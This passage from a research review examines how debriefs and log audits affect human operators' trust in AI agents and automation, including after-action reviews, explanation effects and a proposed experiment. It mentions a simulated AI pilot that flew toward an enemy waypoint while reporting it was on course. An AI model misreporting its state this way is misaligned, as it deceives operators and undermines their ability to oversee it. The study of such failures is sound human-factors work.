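Vineis and colleagues automate part of the last check. Their system divides a task into requirements, such as finding a date or confirming a name. At each step in the log, a language model makes claims about whether the agent is treating a requirement as settled and whether the agent has evidence for it. Each claim must point to a specific place in the log, and ordinary code rejects claims without a valid pointer. A language model then writes the explanation using only the remaining claims.

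The system can expose two kinds of mistake that a simple summary might hide. An agent may act on information that nothing in the log supports, or it may receive evidence and fail to use it. In the vehicle example, the planner never received the 14:00 report, so the fault was in the data link. If it had received the report and still treated the coastal route as clear, it would have made the second kind of mistake.

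However, a valid pointer doesn't prove a claim is true. Vineis and colleagues count an agent's own written reflections as internal evidence, so an agent can support a claim with something it wrote earlier. Their system labels this separately from outside evidence, such as a search result. A crew should give the outside evidence more weight.

People analysed 32 of the logs by hand to test the system. Its reports matched theirs on an average of 90% of the requirements for one agent, 84% for another and 64% for the third, with any discrepancy counted as an error. The third agent's logs mostly contained its internal reasoning and didn't explicitly show its use of external tools, which may have made them harder to analyse. Vineis and colleagues report that their system was still substantially more faithful than a language model filling in the same report by itself.

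Some mistakes leave too little evidence in a log for these checks to catch them. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), people were better at judging whether an AI agent had completed its task when they could see a structured record of its work. But the record was little help with an error in the content of a CV, which they could find only by questioning the text. If an operator types the wrong coordinates into a planner, the log will record those coordinates, and every rerun will send the vehicle to the same wrong place.

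## When debriefing improves trust, and when it only raises it

A good log and a few reruns can give a crew an accurate account of what the machine did, but the crew may still be no better at judging when to rely on it on the next mission. They could leave the debrief trusting the machine more because its reasons sounded sensible, and then accept its bad advice as readily as its good advice.

### What debriefs do for human teams

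Most of the evidence on debriefs comes from people working with other people. In *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?*, Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples, totaling 2,136 participants, and found that debriefs improved effectiveness by about 25% on average (d = 0.67).

This d is Cohen's d, not the d′ in the earlier examples. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores vary within a group. If crews without a debrief average 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a d of 0.67 means that crews with a debrief average 76.7.

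That score is only about 10% higher, so the 25% probably refers to rank. If scores follow a normal curve, the average crew with a debrief does better than about 75% of crews without one, compared with 50% for the average crew without a debrief.

*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later meta-analysis of 61 studies by Keiser and Arthur (2021) also found practical benefits. *Training Human-Robot Teams by Improving Transparency Through a Virtual Spectator Interface* (Dallas, Qiang and colleagues, 2025) cites both meta-analyses as evidence that debriefs help people regardless of format.

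These averages don't show that a debrief with a machine works. When a pilot and a navigator discuss a mistake, both can change what they do next time, but a decision aid may behave as before until its developers change it. Performance can also improve without any change in how people treat advice. A crew that learns it was slow to answer the radio may score better on the next mission even if it still accepts every recommendation.

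### Reviewing a mission with two robots

Dallas and colleagues studied reviews with people learning to work with robots. Their 66 participants, with an average age of 24, supervised two simulated uncrewed ground vehicles on separate routes and took over driving when a vehicle stopped at a hazard. The vehicles also flagged target objects but sometimes flagged the wrong ones, so participants had to check and correct the flags.

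After the first mission, an experimenter reviewed four moments with each participant and described what the participant should have done. One group had only this spoken review, while a second also watched a recording of their screen. A third used the Virtual Spectator Interface, a replay that outlined vehicles in colour to show their status, highlighted hazards and displayed the participant's control inputs. Everyone then completed a second mission on a new map.

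| Type of review | Average improvement in performance | Average improvement in situation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken only | 20% | 20% |
| Screen recording | 16% | 10% |
| Spectator interface | 24% | 19% |

The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Across all participants, performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 points. Situation awareness rose from 22 to 24 out of 30, a borderline result.

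Practice could account for all of this improvement, because every group had a review. Dallas and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend adding a group without a review. Their performance score is also hard to interpret, because it adds a time, where less is better, to a count of correct flagging decisions, where more is better, and they don't explain how they converted one into the other.

The interface looked most promising for the 28 people whose situation awareness was below average on the first mission. Their scores improved by 72% with the interface, 42% with the spoken review and 22% with the recording. However, the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = .10), and percentages make gains from a low starting point look larger. A five-point gain is 50% for someone who starts at 10 but 25% for someone who starts at 20.

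Dallas and colleagues didn't measure trust, but the flagging task could have provided a better test. A participant who keeps the robot's correct flags and removes the wrong ones is relying on it appropriately. They combined these decisions with driving times, so their results don't show whether the review improved the decisions. Each mission also had only four of them.

### Seven steps for finding faults

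Khanna and colleagues tested a more structured review called AAR/AI, short for After-Action Review for AI. Mai and colleagues had introduced the method earlier, adapting it from the reviews that the US Army devised for assessing human decisions. A facilitator leads the review, and one or more people assess the machine. For the vehicle task, the seven steps could go like this:

1. The facilitator describes the task, which is to choose one of two vehicles within 25 seconds.
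2. The facilitator explains the Recommender's objective, which is to find the vehicle with the highest weighted score.
3. For each decision under review, the facilitator describes what should have happened. With rain on the coastal route, the Recommender should have proposed the inland vehicle.
4. The operator identifies what happened instead. The Recommender proposed the coastal vehicle.
5. The operator works out why, and finds that the calculation used an old weather report.
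6. The operator draws a lesson from this decision, such as to compare the time of the weather report with the time on the map.
7. After the last decision, the operator looks for a pattern. If three of five mistakes involved old weather data and none involved fuel, the weather is the first thing to check.

In the experiment, 65 people watched a replay of an AI agent losing a strategy game and looked for problems in its reasoning at two points. All of them had experience with such games, and none had taken a class in AI or machine learning. Khanna and colleagues randomly assigned 33 of them to use AAR/AI.

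Everyone saw the same explanation, a diagram showing the moves the agent had considered, what it predicted would happen after each one, and its estimated chance of winning. The diagram contained ten known bugs. In one, the agent predicted that its opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that made them and a building can produce only one unit per round.

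People using AAR/AI had to describe what the agent had done, why they thought it had done so, and what they would change. They also had to finish each row of the diagram before moving on, and could label the problems they found. The others described only what the agent had done, then searched the diagram however they liked.

| Average per person | With AAR/AI | Without AAR/AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
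| Share of the ten bugs found | 23% | 8% |
| Share of reports that matched a bug | 18% | 12% |

All three differences were statistically significant, the last one only narrowly (p = .046). Khanna and colleagues also write that people using AAR/AI were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug, but that figure is an odds ratio, which overstates the difference in likelihood. The share of bugs found was about three times as high.

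This is good evidence that the way people review an explanation affects what they learn from it. But even the participants who used AAR/AI missed more than three-quarters of the bugs, and about 11 of their 13 reports didn't match any known bug. Some of those reports may have described real weaknesses, because the researchers had told participants to report anything they considered a problem. An operator who leaves a debrief with many false suspicions could start rejecting good advice.

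The experiment compared two ways of reviewing the same game, so it doesn't show how either compares with no review. It also can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the labels or the rule about finishing each row. Participants knew in advance that the agent would lose, which gave them a reason to look for mistakes. A crew whose mission went well might look for them less carefully.

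Nobody in the study worked with the agent afterwards. Finding a fault should help an operator reject bad advice later, but they would also have to remember the fault and recognise it under time pressure.

### A good explanation for a bad decision

An explanation can support trust in a decision that turns out to be wrong. In *The Journey or the Destination*, Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) asked 82 people, mostly university students, to follow a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission and reach a supply drop in time. A video and a training mission had shown them the planned route across a bridge, but during the actual mission the robot left that route.

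The robot told half the participants that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up, and said nothing to the others. A text message later told participants either that they had crossed the riverbed and arrived two minutes early, or that quicksand had blocked the crossing and the mission had failed. Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points during the mission.

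Ratings stayed steady after the route change if the robot explained it and fell if it didn't, leaving a gap of 1.2 points. The gap was still 0.8 points after participants learned the outcome. Success or failure made a larger difference, 1.6 points, and the two effects appeared to be independent.

If these effects add up, the final ratings after a success would be about 5.7 with the explanation and 4.9 without it. After a failure, they would be about 4.1 and 3.3. The explanation would therefore have raised the final rating by the same amount whether the robot had made a good decision or a bad one.

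Participants couldn't see the river when the robot turned, so they couldn't check its claim. Until they learned the outcome, those who heard the explanation trusted the robot about equally whether or not the new route would work. A debrief has an advantage because the crew can compare the explanation with what happened.

But outcomes can also mislead a crew. Kox and colleagues describe outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision made under uncertainty by its result. Suppose the robot correctly estimates that a shortcut has a 90% chance of working and the only alternative has a 60% chance. The shortcut will still fail one time in ten. A crew that looks only at the result may learn to reject good advice, so a debrief should also establish whether the robot's advice made sense given the information it had.

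The participants had to stay close to the robot and couldn't choose another route, so the experiment shows how their trust ratings changed but not how they would have acted on that trust. The robot that explained itself was also the only one that spoke, so its voice may have contributed to the effect. Kox and colleagues consider this unlikely because its spoken updates made no difference during the training mission, when it followed the expected route.

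Explanations don't always raise trust. In Körber and colleagues' takeover experiment, the explanation mainly helped people feel they understood the car. That could still be useful if people became better at deciding when to rely on the car, but this would need a separate measurement.

### Trust that survives failures

In Johnson and colleagues' study of 30 drone teams, higher trust ratings didn't go with better handling of failures. In calibration training, participants were told that their supposed AI pilot was still in development and prone to mistakes, and they saw it respond late during a practice mission. After five real missions, teams with this training agreed more strongly with the statement "I trusted the pilot" than the other teams. But scores on a longer questionnaire about the pilot's ability, benevolence and integrity did not differ reliably between the groups.

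By then, the pilot had failed in several ways. In one simulated hijacking, it flew toward an enemy waypoint while reporting that it was on the correct course. Trust that stays steady after such failures isn't necessarily calibrated. Teams given coordination training handled the pilot's failures better, but at the end they trusted it less than teams given calibration training.

Only the pilot could control the aircraft's flight path, so the teams couldn't choose another way to complete the task. Johnson and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust might help more when people have such a choice.

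The researchers gave this training before the missions, so it could offer only a general warning and one staged malfunction. A debrief after the hijacking could have covered the signs that the aircraft was off course. That might have helped teams recognise a similar failure, though the experiment didn't test this.

### What pilots report and what they do

Operators may report more trust in a machine after a debrief but still use it exactly as before. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) addresses this problem. It is a companion report to Vogl and colleagues' study, from the same US Army laboratory. Seventeen Army aviators, with an average of about 2,190 flight hours, did the same four simulated jobs as in the Vogl study, in rounds of about five minutes.

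The automation was 70% accurate in two rounds and 90% accurate in the other two. The aviators could turn it on for any job, on their own initiative or after a prompt. Before the first round, they completed a questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation, and after each round they completed another about their trust in this system.

In questionnaires, aviators who tended to trust automation in general also reported more trust in this system. But neither measure predicted how long they used it, whether they turned it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt. The type of job was a much better predictor. Each job came up 68 times, once per aviator per round. The aviators turned the automation on without a prompt 59 times for managing fuel and 51 times for tracking a target, but only 25 times for radio calls and 24 times for warning lights. They were also more likely to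 follow prompts when their workload was high.

With 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and use. Still, the results are a good reason not to substitute a questionnaire for observing what people do.

The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy. They may have failed to notice the difference or adjust to it, but Ranes and colleagues suggest instead that they may have considered both levels good enough. If a busy pilot would handle only 60% of radio calls correctly by hand, automation that gets either 70% or 90% right is worth using. To judge whether someone relies on a machine appropriately, researchers need to know how well that person would do without it.

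Knowing how reliable a machine is can change how people use it, but it may not. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) describes a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The review also describes a 2008 study of a combat identification aid, in which people who knew how reliable the aid was relied on it more than people who didn't.

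A rating of 5 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire doesn't correspond to any particular level of machine accuracy, so a rise from 4 to 5 could bring an operator closer to the right level of trust or take them past it.

### Four conditions

There is reason to expect a debrief to work better if the crew saw something unexpected, the account is true and specific, the crew reviews failures as well as successes, and the same system flies again. The table separates evidence that each condition affects reported trust from evidence that it helps operators later accept good advice and reject bad advice.

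| Condition | Reported trust | Later decisions about advice |
|---|---|---|
| The crew saw something unexpected | Suggested | Untested |
| The account is true and specific | Untested | Untested |
| The crew reviews failures as well as successes | Suggested | Untested |
| The same system flies again | Untested | Untested |

The evidence for the first condition comes from Kox and colleagues, who found that a robot's messages affected trust only when the robot left the expected route. They link this to Miller's displaced transparency, because people already knew from the video what to expect. But the robot sent its explanations during the mission, so the result suggests but doesn't show that surprises are also worth explaining in a debrief.

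A debrief limited to surprises would miss some of the mistakes the operator most needs to learn about. Suppose a decision aid gives 20 pieces of bad advice and the operator notices and rejects 15. The other five won't seem surprising if the operator never realised they were wrong, so someone has to find them in the log.

To test the second condition, researchers would have to compare true debriefs with false ones. In Kox and colleagues' failed missions, the robot wrongly judged that the river had dried up enough to cross, yet its explanation still supported trust. An explanation can therefore raise trust without being true, but an operator who acts on a false one may make worse decisions.

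The account also has to be specific enough to use. Suppose an aid that chooses between two vehicles makes 100 recommendations, and 20 are wrong. Fifteen of the 100 rely on old weather reports, and 12 of those are wrong. An operator who learns about this fault and rejects all 15 will make 89 correct decisions, accepting 77 of the 80 good recommendations and rejecting 12 of the 20 bad ones.

Another operator learns only that the aid is wrong one time in five. If that operator rejects 20 of 100 recommendations at random, they will reject about 16 good ones and four bad ones. They will then make about 68 correct decisions, compared with 80 if they had accepted every recommendation.

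Two studies give some indirect support for reviewing failures. Khanna and colleagues showed that people can find faults in a game the agent lost. In Johnson and colleagues' study, warnings about the pilot's weaknesses affected one of two measures of trust. Neither team compared a review of failures with a review of successes alone.

Reviewing too many failures could also distort the crew's view. If they look at all 20 wrong recommendations but only five of the 80 right ones, the aid will appear wrong 80% of the time. The debrief should include the overall record to show how unusual the failures were.

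The final condition is easy to overlook in a laboratory because participants usually work with the same system throughout, as Dallas and colleagues' participants did before and after the review. To test it, researchers could repair a known fault for half the operators after the debrief and tell them about the repair. The old fault should then no longer lead these operators to reject advice. If it still does, the debrief has left them with an outdated lesson that being told about the repair didn't correct.

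### A test on new missions

No experiment appears to have tested whether operators who debrief with a machine become better at judging its advice on later missions than operators who don't. Gu and colleagues' planned study of their replay tool would come close, but its participants would work alongside an agent rather than accept or reject its recommendations.

A suitable test would begin with missions in which operators receive both good and bad advice and can reject it. Researchers would then randomly assign some operators to a debrief and others to practise for the same amount of time. Both groups would fly new missions with the same system, and the researchers would record how much good and bad advice each operator accepted. The practice group is needed because operators may improve with experience even without a debrief.

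These invented results show what researchers should look for. The aid gives good advice 80 times and bad advice 20 times. The operator chooses between two vehicles, so rejecting bad advice always leads to the right choice.

| Operators | Good advice accepted (of 80) | Bad advice accepted (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After practice only | 64 | 10 | 74 | 0.8 |
| After debrief X | 72 | 5 | 87 | 2.0 |
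| After debrief Y | 76 | 16 | 80 | 0.8 |

Both debriefs could raise trust ratings, and both lead to more correct decisions than practice alone. But only debrief X improves operators' ability to tell good advice from bad. Debrief Y makes them accept more of both, which helps here because most of the advice is good.

Debrief Y would do harm if the aid were right only half the time. At the same acceptance rates, operators who had debrief Y would make 57 or 58 right decisions out of 100, compared with 65 for those who had only practised. Researchers should therefore report results for good and bad advice separately, instead of only a total score.

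The new missions should include the fault from the debrief and one the crew hasn't seen. If operators catch only the familiar fault, they have learned a useful check. If they also catch the new one, they may understand the system better overall. If they start to overlook the new fault because they're focused on the old one, the debrief has made them worse at part of the job.

To measure a change, the experiment would need to include more bad advice than Mercado and colleagues' study, which had only three missions with wrong advice per block. If the debrief reduced the share of bad advice accepted from 50% to 35%, and individual operators' rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the researchers would need about 30 operators in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

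That is feasible with students or military pilots but difficult with astronauts. A smaller study could have each crew work with two similar aids and debrief them on only one. Each crew would serve as its own comparison, though lessons about one aid could affect how the crew treats the other. The researchers could reduce this problem by giving the aids different faults and varying which aid the debrief covers.
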